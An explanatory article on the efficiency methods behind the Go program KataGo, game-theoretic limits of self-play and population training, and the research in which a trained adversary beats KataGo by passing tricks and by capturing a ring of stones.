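The networks of AlphaZero and KataGo consist mainly of convolutions, layers that compute each point's features from a small neighbourhood around it. The neighbourhood is usually 3 × 3, so information travels one point per layer. KataGo's first network had an initial layer that reached two points, followed by 12 layers that each reached one. A stone could therefore influence features at most 14 points away through convolution alone, which is too few to cross a 19 × 19 board. Larger networks can cover the distance, but they have to use many layers to carry the information across.

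Playing Go well requires information from the whole board. In a ko fight, the right move in one corner depends on the threats available in the others. Strong players also choose simple moves when they are ahead and complicated ones when they are behind, and they have to look at the entire board to know who is ahead.

Global pooling provides a shortcut. At two or three places in the network, and again just before the policy output, KataGo summarises each of a set of channels by its average over the board, the same average scaled by the board's width, and its maximum. The network then adds a weighted mix of these summaries to the features at every point:

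new xᵢ(point) = xᵢ(point) + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ gⱼ

where xᵢ is a feature, the gⱼ are the summaries and the weights wᵢⱼ come from training. The added amount is the same everywhere, so the shortcut can broadcast "a large ko threat exists" but not, by itself, where the threat is. The scaled average helps one network handle all the board sizes KataGo trains on, from 9 × 9 to 19 × 19.

### More to learn from each game

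KataGo's other general method is to predict the opponent's next move. The policy output gets a second channel, and the loss gets an extra term:

−0.15 × Σ π_opp(a) log p_opp(a)

Here π_opp is the policy label from the opponent's next turn, and p_opp is the network's prediction of it. KataGo never uses this prediction in play. It is used in training to make the shared layers learn features that also help predict the opponent's reply. This adds almost no computation, because the label is already in the game record.

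The same idea is more powerful when applied to the result. Suppose a program loses because it thought a group in one corner was alive. The value label records the loss but not which part of the board was to blame. KataGo also predicts who will own each point at the end:

ownership loss = −(1.5 / b²) × Σ o(point, player) log ô(point, player)

In this formula b is the board's width, o is 1 if the player ends up owning the point, 0 if not and 0.5 if the two players share it, and ô is the prediction. A mistake about the corner now produces large errors at the points there. Dividing by b² gives all the points together the same weight in the loss as the prediction of the winner, 1.5.

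The network predicts the final score difference as well, as a probability for each possible score. One loss term rewards probability on the exact score, and by that measure a guess that misses by one point is as wrong as one that misses by fifty. A second term compares running totals:

0.02 × Σₓ (Σ_{y<x} [s(y) − ŝ(y)])²

where s puts all its weight on the true score and ŝ is the prediction. A network that put all its belief on a score d points away would pay 0.02 × d, so nearer misses cost less.

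Wu suggests that, as a general rule, a network that predicts a sum or combination of smaller events should also predict the events themselves. This is easy in board games because the final position records all of them. Many other tasks produce only an overall result, with no record of which parts led to it.

KataGo also receives some Go knowledge directly. Its inputs mark stones with one, two or three liberties, stones that a ladder can capture, moves that start such a ladder, and areas that are provably safe however many moves in a row the opponent makes. Two small rules about passing shorten the ends of games. KataGo still starts from random play and uses no human games, but it is a less pure example than AlphaZero of learning from the rules alone.

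### What each method was worth

To measure each method's effect, Wu repeated the first two days of training with only that method removed. He then rated the resulting networks using about 147,000 games between them.

| Method removed | Elo after about two days | Elo lost | Speed-up from the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,329 | | |
| Playout cap randomization | 1,242 | 87 | 1.37 |
| Forced playouts and policy target pruning | 1,276 | 53 | 1.25 |
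| Global pooling | 1,153 | 176 | 1.60 |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1,255 | 74 | 1.30 |
| Predicting ownership and score | 1,139 | 190 | 1.65 |
| Go-specific inputs and passing rules | 1,168 | 161 | 1.55 |

The last column compares the training computation needed to reach equal strength. Without global pooling, the program reached 1,153 Elo after two days, using 1.6 times as much computation as the complete program needed to reach that rating.

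The product of the six factors is about 9.1. The four general methods contribute a factor of 3.6 and the two that depend on Go contribute a factor of 2.6, so more than half of the measured gain, on a multiplicative scale, would be available to programs for other games. The ownership method is a borderline case because its principle is general but its labels are specific to Go.

Multiplying the factors assumes that the methods act independently, and Wu did not test this by removing all six at once. The product understates the combined benefit of two methods if they partly solve the same problem, because when one is removed, the other makes up for some of the loss. It overstates the benefit if each method works better alongside the other, because the shared gain is lost whichever one is removed and so is counted twice.

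That leaves a factor of about 5.5 between 9.1 and 50. Part of it probably comes from the short length of the tests. Global pooling, pruning and predicting replies helped little at first and more later, and Wu suspects that their value would have kept growing after the second day. The table also omits features that all the test runs shared, such as starting with small networks. Wu attributes some of the remainder to differences in infrastructure and implementation. The total factor of 50 is well established, but it is only partly explained because nobody has rebuilt ELF into KataGo step by step to measure the effect of each change.

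### Improvements since 2019

KataGo's developers said that the next run, which began in December 2019, learned 1.5 to 2 times as efficiently as the one in the paper. After seven and a half days, its network was 185 Elo stronger than its predecessor of the same size. If this gain multiplies the earlier fiftyfold reduction, KataGo could by then have matched ELF with 1/75 to 1/100 of ELF's computation.

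Other improvements strengthened the search without changing the network. Wu, posting as lightvector, estimated in *KataGo 1.9.0 released!* that one set of them added about 75 Elo, enough to win 61% of games against the older search. According to KataGo's training site, doubling a program's speed adds an estimated 150 to 250 Elo, so the new search improved play about as much as hardware 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast would have.

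In March 2022 KataGo replaced its search tree with a graph. Players can often reach the same position by playing moves in different orders. A tree stores and evaluates that position separately for each order, while a graph stores it once and uses the same search results for every order.

The networks also improved. A January 2023 design with 18 larger blocks was about as strong as the previous 60-block networks and ran faster. Its 28-block successor in May 2024 ran more slowly but was expected to win even when given equal time. In March 2026 an outside contributor released a strong network trained mostly on KataGo's existing public games with a new optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors, so earlier training had evidently not learned everything it could from those games.

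The largest recent change is the switch to transformers, the type of network behind large language models. A transformer's attention mechanism lets each point on the board draw information selectively from any other point in a single layer. Global pooling also spread information across the board, but only as a summary broadcast to every point. KataGo 1.17.0, released on 29 July 2026, was the first version to support transformers officially. Its developers described them as "stronger and more efficient than all the prior models", and the public run began using them for self-play about a month later, with the training problems already mentioned.

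The site's announcement gives no Elo gain, and there is little outside evidence. *Transformers are here*, by AI Sensei, a company that sells computer analysis of Go games, reports significantly stronger analysis at essentially the same speed, with fewer misreadings of complicated fights. These improvements don't establish whether the new networks also judge rings of stones correctly.

A firmer figure comes from Leela Chess Zero, a volunteer project that applies the AlphaZero method to chess and moved to transformers earlier. The project's *Transformer Progress* (2024) reports that its BT4 transformer, playing without search, was 270 Elo stronger than its best convolutional network while using fewer weights and less computation. That figure does not carry over directly to play with search, because search can correct some of a weaker network's mistakes.

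### Starting games from chosen positions

With all these methods, nearly every training game still starts from the opening position, as in AlphaZero. AlphaZero varies its moves mainly in the first part of the game, so it explores late positions poorly. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (Trudeau and Bowling, 2023) introduced Go-Exploit, a method that keeps an archive of earlier positions and starts many games from them.

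The program starts each game normally with probability λ. Otherwise it picks a random position from the archive and plays on from there, again choosing its first few moves with some randomness. One version of Go-Exploit archives positions that occurred in games, and the other archives positions considered during search, because the network's evaluation of those positions affects which moves the program chooses even if no game ever reaches them.

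Shorter games also produce more results for the same amount of search. A 60-move game started at move 40 takes a third as much search as a full game and still ends in a win or a loss. Because the starting positions already provide variety, the program can play the rest of the game closer to its best, which makes the result a better guide to the position's value.

Trudeau and Bowling tested Go-Exploit on Connect Four and 9 × 9 Go. It learned faster than standard AlphaZero and KataGo's way of choosing starting positions, and adding KataGo's other methods improved it further. Because they measured average performance over a fixed amount of training, the result does not show that Go-Exploit would eventually reach a higher plateau. Nor does it show that Go-Exploit would keep its advantage on a full-sized board.

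KataGo's developers have turned networks into specialists by starting training games from chosen positions. They produced the *Finetuned 9x9 Neural Net* by running games on three GPUs for several months from a large and varied set of 9 × 9 positions. It is much stronger on that board than KataGo's main networks.

In an earlier experiment, Wu trained KataGo on a single Go problem that modern programs had all failed to solve, starting from a network about as strong as ELF. According to *Updates and a New Run*, a post on the blog of Jane Street, the trading firm that employed Wu, this took a week on 28 GPUs. That is more than a third of the computation used for the entire 2019 run. Chosen starting positions can focus training on a known weakness, but someone has to identify the weakness first, and the method takes too much computation to use on every difficult position.

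### Self-play chess on eight GPUs

*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) gives some evidence of how far such savings carry over to another game. Braun trained a chess program from random weights in two and a half days on one machine with eight GPUs. The program played 3.25 million games, and its final network has 6.32 million weights, which is small by current standards.

The final design uses several of KataGo's ideas. The network starts small and grows, every second block pools information from the whole board, and an extra output predicts the policy label of the next turn, with a weight of 0.15 as in KataGo. Another output predicts how many moves remain, replacing KataGo's ownership prediction, which doesn't apply to chess. About half the games start from archived positions that still have promising alternatives to explore, and the rest start after a few random moves.

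Braun rated the program in 100-game matches against the chess engine Stockfish 13, whose search he limited to fixed sizes at which its strength was known.

| Searches per move | Rating | Gain over previous row |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy only) | 1,658 | |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

The search that earned the highest rating takes an estimated five seconds or less per move. Each tenfold increase in search raised the rating by less than the one before, although the two largest searches also ran several lines in parallel, which makes each step slightly less informed. The run used 20 GPU-days and KataGo's used about 500, but the games and measures of strength differ too much to call this a further 25-fold saving.

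Braun reports several plausible changes that did not help. Some improved the part of the system they targeted but left the finished player no stronger, and others had drawbacks that outweighed their benefits. A faster network engine, for instance, helps only if the program finishes more games and learns from them. A network that fits the stored positions better may still play no better. Cutting the search saves time only when training was waiting for new games. Braun also tried tuning the chess settings on 7 × 7 and 9 × 9 Go, which takes less computation to play. The small games gave the first player a large advantage and ended quickly, and their value was so easy to learn that good settings for them seemed unlikely to suit chess.

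Braun softened the result labels for positions far from the end of a game, hoping to encourage quicker wins. He kept this change in the final design, but it is still unclear whether it helps. He also warns that KataGo's mix of fast and full searches may suit long Go games better than chess. His final rating is therefore stronger evidence for the combined design than for any single change.

### Who found the savings

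People found KataGo's methods, often outside self-play. Global pooling and ownership prediction came from Wu's earlier experiments with networks that learned mainly from professional players' games. Human games therefore influenced the design of KataGo's training, although KataGo did not train on them. Facebook's researchers had already trained an older Go program, Darkforest, to predict future moves, and another Go project had tried predicting ownership and score. Self-play made it possible to test these ideas, since a network trained with a good method beats one trained without it.

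The 1.4 GPU-years exclude some of the computation used in this research, namely a first serious run in February 2019, which took seven days on up to 35 GPUs, and the ten short comparison runs, which add up to about 20 days of training. Counting these runs would reduce the saving for the first program to use the methods, but not for programs that copy them.

Because the savings from these methods multiply, each new method saves more in absolute terms when a program already has the others, and together they can save a very large amount of computation. But a 50-fold saving is equivalent to only five to six doublings of computation. If every doubling adds the same number of Elo points, the program gets a one-time gain, and progress then slows as before. Wu suspects that some methods matter more later in training, which would also make strength rise somewhat faster with computation, but his runs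 were too short to settle this.

The savings would compound only if the self-play loop found new methods itself, or if a stronger KataGo made the next method easier for people to find. Wu's paper shows neither. The mid-2019 run surpassed February's in half the time on fewer GPUs, and improvements for the following run brought a further saving of a factor of 1.5 to 2. Two steps are too few to establish a trend, but they do not suggest that each saving made the next one larger.

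## Why beating yourself does not make you unbeatable

KataGo made self-play training take less compute, but the program still learns by playing itself. Game theorists studied this kind of learning long before AlphaZero, mostly in games small enough to write down as a table. They have identified conditions under which it produces a player that nobody can exploit, but an AlphaZero-style loop meets only some of them.

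### Two ways to learn rock-paper-scissors

Suppose a player starts with rock and trains every new version to beat the latest one. The new versions play paper, scissors, rock, and so on. Each one beats its predecessor, but all of them are as exploitable as the original.

In fictitious play, each new move is instead the best answer to the average of all the opponent's past moves. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (not the Wang who attacked KataGo), gives the exact sequence when both players start with rock and break ties in the order rock, paper, scissors. They play one rock, three papers, five scissors, seven rocks and so on, each run two moves longer than the last. The shares of the three moves slowly even out:

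| Rounds | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0.22 |
| 36 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 0.11 |
| 900 | 280 | 300 | 320 | 0.022 |
| 90,000 | 29,800 | 30,000 | 30,200 | 0.0022 |

After nine rounds, the mix is one part rock, three parts paper and five parts scissors. An opponent who always plays rock against it wins five times in nine and loses three times, an average gain of 2/9, or about 0.22, per game. Playing a hundred times as many rounds cuts this exploitability to a tenth.

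However, only the average improves. After round 900, both players choose rock 61 times in a row, and anyone facing one of them could have won each of those rounds with paper. To be hard to exploit, a player has to pick moves at random from the whole history.

Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the average strategy converges to unexploitable play in every two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss and each side has finitely many strategies, though this may take a very long time. In rock-paper-scissors, exploitability falls in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds, and Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that this rate holds generally. Wang disproved the conjecture with a game of ten strategies per player in which exploitability falls only in proportion to one over the cube root.

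Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, used ChatGPT and Gemini to help construct games in which exploitability falls with only the fourth root of the number of rounds, the fifth root, or any higher root. In their eighth-root game, which has 76 strategies per player, halving the exploitability takes about 256 times as many rounds, compared with four times as many in rock-paper-scissors. These games were built as worst cases, but they show that fictitious play isn't guaranteed to converge quickly in every game.

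### Where an AlphaZero-style loop departs from the theorem

Go fits Robinson's theorem as a game, since it has two opposed players and, with a limit on game length, finitely many strategies. The training loop doesn't fit, for four reasons:

- Fictitious play requires an exact best response in every round. A round of AlphaZero-style training only moves the network a little towards the results of a search that the same network guided.
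- Fictitious play uses the whole history. AlphaGo Zero's window of 500,000 games covered, by the end, about 10% of its three-day run and under 2% of its 40-day run. Each game was also between copies of one version, so nothing ensured that the program could still beat much older ones.
- In a table game, a player can calculate how every strategy would have done, including strategies that nobody has tried. A Go program learns about a line of play only if its games or searches reach it. If both sides avoid certain positions, the network's judgement of them is a guess based on other positions.
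- The theorem is about the average of all versions, whereas the finished program is normally the latest network.

The last difference matters less in Go than in rock-paper-scissors. Go players take turns and see the whole board, so perfect play doesn't require randomness, and a single network could in principle achieve it. But Robinson's theorem doesn't guarantee that the latest network will play perfectly.

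Self-play still removes many weaknesses. Wang and colleagues point out that it tends to find easily discovered exploits, which training then corrects. The weaknesses that remain are mostly ones a program is unlikely to encounter when it plays against itself.

### Skill and cycles

How much the departures matter depends on how closely a game resembles rock-paper-scissors. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, showed how to separate skill from cycles. Let φ(v, w) be the advantage of program v over program w, such as its win probability minus one half. Then

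φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w) + c(v, w)

where f gives each program a rating and c is a purely cyclic part, in which every program's advantages and disadvantages average out to zero. Here is the split for three invented programs:

| Match | Win rate of the first program | Advantage φ | Part due to ratings | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 75% | +0.25 | +0.05 | +0.20 |
| B against C | 75% | +0.25 | +0.05 | +0.20 |
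| C against A | 60% | +0.10 | −0.10 | +0.20 |

A has the highest rating and still loses to C. If self-play starts with C and moves to B and then A, each new program beats the one before it, but the last program loses to the first. According to Balduzzi and colleagues, self-play relies on local improvements adding up to global ones, which happens only if the cyclic part is small.

Games among known players cannot show that an agent is hard to exploit. If nobody had ever played scissors, paper would look better than rock. KataGo's internal ratings have the same limitation.

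Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argue in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that the games people enjoy contain enormous cycles, but mostly among mediocre players. They picture such a game as a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents how many strategies at that level beat one another in circles. The top is narrow at the bottom, because few strategies lose to everything, wide in the middle, and narrow again near perfect play.

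"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that Go has a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies, each of which beats the next, with the last beating the first. In the construction, each player opens with stones on its own half of the board, in an order that encodes an identification number. Both players then look up the two numbers in a prearranged table that lists the winner, and the other player makes sure to lose, by resigning if necessary. Because the table can prescribe any pattern of wins, it can prescribe a cycle. Nobody trying to win would play like this, so the paper places these strategies in the middle of the spinning top, at intermediate skill.

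The evidence that real games narrow near perfect play comes from experiments. For each game, Czarnecki and colleagues created about 1,000 players by running standard search algorithms with different depths and random seeds. They found a mix of players that no single player could beat, set its members aside as the top layer, and repeated the process with the rest. The layers were largest at middling strength. However, their Go test used a 3 × 3 board, and even there the strongest layers contained several styles of play.

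In simulations with populations of different sizes, each step replaced the population's oldest member with the weakest player that could beat the current population on average. Small populations cycled among strategies, while those above a critical size nearly always reached the best ones. Self-play against the latest version uses a population of one, which should be enough only where the top is very narrow.

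Wang and colleagues trained an adversary that usually beats KataGo, even when KataGo searches deeply enough to be superhuman. The adversary still loses to most amateurs, who have no realistic chance against KataGo. If superhuman Go programs are in that narrow part, anyone who beats them should be very strong too, and the adversary is not. In a table of only KataGo, the adversary and one of these amateurs, the layering method would put all three in the top layer.

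The spinning top may still describe players who are trying to play well in general. Unlike the adversary, none of the 1,000 sampled players had trained to exploit a particular opponent. KataGo may also be further from perfect play than its results against humans suggest, in which case it has not yet reached the narrow part.

### Estimating exploitability by training an attacker

Nobody can check every possible opponent in a large game, but any opponent that beats a program sets a minimum for its exploitability. In Go, count a win as 1 and a loss as −1, and let the attacker play both colours equally often. The results of perfect play for Black and White then cancel out, which leaves

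exploitability ≥ 2w − 1

where w is the attacker's win rate. An attacker that wins 65% of its games shows that exploitability is at least 0.30, and one that wins 90% shows that it is at least 0.80. A failed attack sets no maximum, because a better attacker might succeed.

Timbers and colleagues train the attacker much as AlphaZero trains, but against the frozen victim. When the attacker's search reaches the victim's turn, it predicts the move with the victim's own policy, so the search looks for moves that work against this particular player. In games with hidden cards, the attacker also infers the victim's likely cards from how the victim has played.

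The first tests of the method used opponents with known weaknesses. Against random players, it won between 90% and 100% of what a perfect attacker could win in poker, the bidding game Goofspiel, the pursuit game Scotland Yard, Connect Four and Go.

Results against Slumbot, a strong program for no-limit Texas hold 'em, show how far a lower bound can be below the true value. The new method won 1.259 big blinds per hand from a reproduction of Slumbot (a big blind is the larger forced bet). An older method with rules specific to poker had won up to 4.02 big blinds per hand from the original.

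In Go, the researchers attacked two AlphaZero-style programs that learned their value output differently. The first learned from final results, as AlphaZero did, and the second from its own estimates 25 steps later. The second program won 77% of the games between them. But when both victims used 800 visits per move, the attacker won about 40% of its games against the second program, compared with about 20% against the first. Neither figure is high enough for the formula to give a positive bound, but the comparison suggests that a stronger program is not necessarily harder to exploit.

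The attack worked much better when the researchers started the victim at one visit per move and raised this in stages to 800. Timbers and colleagues describe the results as "around 90%". Wang and colleagues read the same experiment as a 90% win rate against the program without search and 65% against it with 800 visits. They also estimate that at 800 visits the victim, a proprietary AlphaZero replica, was at least as strong as a top-200 professional and possibly superhuman. Each attack used roughly 128 of Google's TPU chips to play games and four for training.

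### Training against many opponents

If the trouble is that a program meets only itself, an obvious remedy is to give it more varied opponents. *Policy-space response oracles* is a general scheme for doing this, which *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) introduced. It starts with one random player and repeats four steps:

1. Play the members of the population against one another and record the average results in a table.
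2. Calculate a mix of members that no member can beat.
3. Train a new player against opponents drawn from that mix.
4. Add the new player to the population.

In rock-paper-scissors, a population that starts with rock adds paper. The best mix is then pure paper, so the next player added is scissors. With all three in the population, the best mix is one third of each, and no new player can beat it. The population reaches this exact answer after two additions, while fictitious play only approximates it after 90,000 rounds. If step 2 instead puts all the weight on the newest member, the scheme cycles again.

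According to *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022), the mix in larger games approaches unexploitable play as the population grows, as long as each round adds players not already in it. The amount of computation depends on the game but rises quickly. A two-player game with 100 members on each side has 10,000 pairings to test, and one more member per side adds 201. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) identifies these test games as the scheme's main use of computation.

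Every new member also needs its own training run. *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* (2022) warns that this takes a lot of data and may not find a good response.

The scheme estimates exploitability as it runs, because the new player's winnings against the mix give a lower bound on how exploitable the mix is. But if training fails to find a winning strategy that exists, the bound stays near zero and the population looks finished even though it can still be beaten. A weakness as obscure as KataGo's could go undetected this way.

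Balduzzi and colleagues tested versions of the scheme on Colonel Blotto, a game in which players divide troops among battlefields and many strategies beat one another in cycles. Training against the best mix did far better than self-play. Their variant, which trains each member to build on its strengths and ignore its weaknesses, did better still.

AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 program for the real-time strategy game StarCraft II, used a league of opponents. The main agents trained against themselves and a pool of past players. DeepMind chose these opponents by a method that *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices* (2019) identifies as prioritized fictitious self-play, which favours opponents the agent has trouble beating. Exploiter agents trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole, and didn't have to play well in general. Once an exploiter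 found a winning trick, a frozen copy of it joined the pool, and the main agents had to learn to beat it.

The league trained 12 agents, each on 32 TPUs for 44 days, about 46 TPU-years in total. It also had a head start from human games. Czarnecki and colleagues suggest such a start places a program higher on the spinning top, where it needs less variety among its opponents.

The exploiters provided running estimates of exploitability, but AlphaStar's main published result was a rating above 99.8% of ranked human players. Even if an agent beats every exploiter in the league, a new exploiter with more time to train might still beat the finished agent, which no longer adapts.

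### Stratego and the search for balance

Another approach keeps self-play but changes how the program learns from it. This matters most in games with hidden information, where a predictable player is easy to exploit. In Stratego, players try to capture each other's flag, and each secretly arranges 40 pieces, so good play needs bluffing and randomness. If a program keeps shifting towards whatever is currently winning, it can circle around the right mix of moves without settling on it.

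DeepMind's DeepNash program deals with this by penalising deviations from a reference strategy, which damps the circling until play settles. The settled strategy becomes the next reference, and repeating the process brings the program closer to unexploitable play. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that DeepNash reached third place on the Stratego site Gravon.

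A much cheaper program has since overtaken it. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, which also learns by self-play. Its training starts with large update steps and a strong penalty for becoming predictable, then reduces both over time. During a game, a separate network predicts the opponent's hidden pieces, and a search tests moves against those predictions.

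| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Training hardware | 1,024 TPU nodes for two to three months | 16 H100 GPUs for a week, then 4 for four days |
| Estimated cost at 2025 prices | $3 million to $4.5 million | under $8,000 |
| Self-play games | 5.5 billion | 163 million |
| Results against humans | 42 wins in 50 online games; 19 wins and 9 losses at the 2023 World Championship | 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws against Pim Niemeijer; 38 wins and 2 losses at the 2025 World Championship |

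One experiment with Ataraxos shows how a program can go wrong by planning only for opponents that play like itself. Ataraxos had a rating of 2,095 without search and 2,218 with its normal search, which includes a penalty for straying from the network's usual play. When the researchers removed the penalty, the rating fell to 1,733, far below its rating without search, because the search picked the best answers to the network's own habits, which other opponents didn't share.

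Stratego is too large for anyone to compute a program's exploitability exactly, so the match against Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player, is a rough substitute. Sokota and colleagues told him the program would not adapt to him, spread the 20 games over three weeks so that he could look for weaknesses, and paid him extra for each win or draw. DeepNash's online opponents had no such reason to look for weaknesses, since they did not know they were facing a program.

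A program can beat top humans without training in a league, even when information is hidden. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, used plain self-play to train a program for an online strategy game in seven days on four GPUs. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. Those players still won 26% and 36% of their games, and we can't tell from the scores alone whether they were lucky or had found a weakness they could exploit repeatedly. A trained attacker could play millions of games against the same frozen program, far more than the few hundred that human opponents can try.

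## How a weak attacker beats KataGo with a ring of stones

Wang and colleagues trained an attacker against KataGo. It played about a million games against frozen copies of the program and learned only how to beat them. The project grew out of a board position one of the researchers composed by hand. Black can always win it by joining a row of separate groups and then capturing the large white group beside them. Two empty points lie between each pair of neighbouring black groups, so whenever White takes one, Black can join the pair by taking the other. A beginner could follow this rule, but when KataGo plays both sides, Black loses 40% of the games.

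Such a position would almost never arise in a real game, and an attacker cannot set it up directly. The researchers therefore looked for an opponent that starts from an empty board, makes only legal moves and still wins.

### Training against a frozen victim

The attack assumes that the victim does not learn between games and that the attacker can run a copy of it. The attacker may feed any position into the victim's network and read the policy and value, but it cannot see the network's weights. Anyone who downloads an open-source Go program has at least this much access.

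Wang and colleagues call their training method victim-play. It follows the AlphaZero-style loop, except that the adversary plays one side and KataGo plays the other. The adversary trains only on positions from its own turns, because also training on KataGo's turns would teach it to imitate KataGo instead of exploiting it.

The adversary's network starts from random weights and has 6 blocks, while the strongest KataGo network it faced has 40. Evaluating a position with the adversary's network takes about 1/48 as much computation. At first the adversary loses almost every game, so the results provide little information about which moves were better. It can still learn from a loss because, like KataGo, it also predicts who will own each point at the end of the game.

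A curriculum of gradually stronger opponents also helps. The main adversary began against an early 6-block KataGo network without search and moved to the next opponent whenever it won more than half its games. After nine intermediate networks, it reached the strongest one that had a reliable rating at the time. It then played that network with search, at 2 visits per move, then 4, then 8, and eventually 131,072. At these stages the adversary had to win 75% of its games before moving on.

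### A search that predicts the victim's replies

When the adversary looks ahead, it uses the victim's network for the victim's turns, as the attacker trained by Timbers and colleagues did. Wang and colleagues tested two main variants of this method, which they call adversarial MCTS.

The sampling variant models the victim as a player without search, so it samples the victim's moves from the victim's policy. It chooses the adversary's moves with the usual PUCT formula. The visit counts and average values exclude unfinished positions where the victim is to move, because the adversary's network never trains on them.

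This makes traps attractive to the adversary. Suppose a move loses to one good reply and wins against all others, and the victim's policy gives the good reply a probability of 5%. With −1 for a loss and +1 for a win, the move is worth 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 on average, so the adversary plays it. An ordinary search would find the good reply, spend most of its visits there and give the move a value near −1.

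The recursive variant runs the victim's own search at each victim turn in the look-ahead. This models a searching victim much better but multiplies the computation. An adversary with 600 visits facing a victim with 4,096 would need about 2.5 million visits per move. The researchers therefore trained with the sampling variant, even though it underestimates a searching victim.

The adversary can avoid some mistakes by simulating even a small part of the victim's search. The researchers found five games in which the adversary had a winning position against KataGo with a million visits, then made a mistake that lost it. The sampling variant repeated all five mistakes. The recursive variant avoided two of them by simulating just 10 victim visits, and all five by simulating 100,000.

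### Winning by passing

The first successful adversary was trained only against KataGo playing without search. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo's strongest network after training for about 20 GPU-days, or 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo.

The adversary secures one corner and scatters hopeless stones across the rest of the board, where KataGo is far ahead. KataGo passes, the adversary also passes, and the game ends. Under Tromp-Taylor scoring, the scattered stones still count as alive and prevent KataGo from scoring the territory around them, while the adversary's corner counts in full.

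In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its last move, its network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% and predicted a victory by 135 points on average, although it was one move away from losing by 86.

Passing was a blunder under the scoring rules in use, even though human players would have agreed to remove the hopeless stones. KataGo receives the scoring rules as an input, and it had trained under these rules at least as often as under any others. It also has optional settings for following human customs, but the researchers had switched them off.

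KataGo mostly avoids the blunder with a little search. The adversary's win rate fell to 15% when KataGo used 8 visits per move. The recursive variant won 88% of games at 8 visits but only 8% at 16.

A hard-coded rule stops the attack by letting KataGo pass only when it has no legal moves left outside its own provably safe territory. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against this patched version. The rule made KataGo only slightly weaker, as the patched version won 461 of 1,000 games against the original when both used 2,048 visits.

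However, the patch created a new weakness in seki, where whoever attacks first loses stones. Passing is then the right move, but the patched program may not be allowed to pass. In one example, it was ahead by 8.5 points but had to play into a seki and lost by 25.5. Another adversary learned to set up such positions. It consistently beat the patched version but lost to the original.

### Winning with a ring

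With passing blocked, the researchers repeated the training from random weights. One of them recalls in the discussion of *Even superhuman Go AIs have surprising failure modes* that, at the start, about half the people he spoke to thought he was extremely unlikely to find a serious weakness, while the other half thought one so obviously existed that demonstrating it was pointless. The new run made so little progress that the team considered cancelling it, but they let it continue on spare GPUs, and the win rate jumped a few days later.

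The adversary had learned to make KataGo build a cyclic group, a connected ring of stones enclosing other stones, and then to capture the whole ring. It used 600 visits per move in these tests:

| KataGo's search | Passing patch | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | Yes | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 visits | No | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | No | 50 | 82% |
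| 10 million visits | No | 50 | 72% |

The results without the patch show that the adversary did not rely on a flaw the patch introduced. More search clearly helped KataGo, although the drop from 82% to 72% could be chance with only 50 games at each setting. Ten million visits is already impractical for most uses, since one move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

In the sample games against KataGo at 4,096 visits on the project's page *Cyclic attack*, the adversary usually won by more than 100 points, and its two losses were by 155.5 and 231.5 points. The margins are large because the adversary gives up most of the board to capture one enormous group, and has almost nothing if the capture fails.

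Training the adversary took about 2,200 GPU-days, which is 14% of the computation used for the KataGo network it attacked and more than four times as much as KataGo's entire 2019 run. A version trained with about half as much computation won 94% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. The adversary played less than 2% as many games as KataGo had, but each game late in the curriculum took a lot of computation because KataGo searched so deeply.

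The adversary won in other ways before it learned the ring, according to a strong player on the team who reviewed games from different stages of training. It won early games because weak KataGo networks miscounted liberties in various ways. After about 220 million training steps, it was surrounding large groups with kos and single stones that KataGo could capture, until the group unexpectedly ran out of liberties. This beat the strongest network without search, but almost never worked against 4,096 visits. The ring became the adversary's main attack at around 270 million steps. The adversary started beating deeper search consistently only near 500 million steps, when its traps began to close further in advance.

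The early 6-block network resisted the middle stage better than the strongest network did. When it was ahead, it seems to have made many defensive moves that a stronger player would normally consider wasteful, and some of them happened to save the group.

### The adversary is a weak player

Tony Wang, the paper's first author and a Go novice, beat the ring-building adversary by 36.5 and 65.5 points, according to the project's *Human games* page. He beat the passing adversary by more than 250 points. The team put the ring-building adversary on the online Go server KGS, where it played over 2,300 games against the public and ranked around 17 kyu, a novice's level.

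A novice would have no chance against KataGo, so the three form a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors.

The human games were an imperfect test because the adversary's search still predicted KataGo's replies instead of a human's. Wang and colleagues doubt that better predictions would have changed the outcome, since the adversary also does poorly against some KataGo networks it was not trained to beat. Its loss to a novice suggests that it did not beat KataGo by being better at Go in general.

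### How a typical game goes

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an explanation of the attack for general readers, gives a recipe that a strong human player can follow. In outline:

1. The attacker builds a small group inside an area where KataGo is strong, with barely enough room to live.
2. KataGo surrounds the small group, and its surrounding stones join into a ring.
3. The attacker loosely surrounds the ring from outside. These outer stones do not need eyes of their own, but they must stop the ring from connecting to KataGo's other groups.
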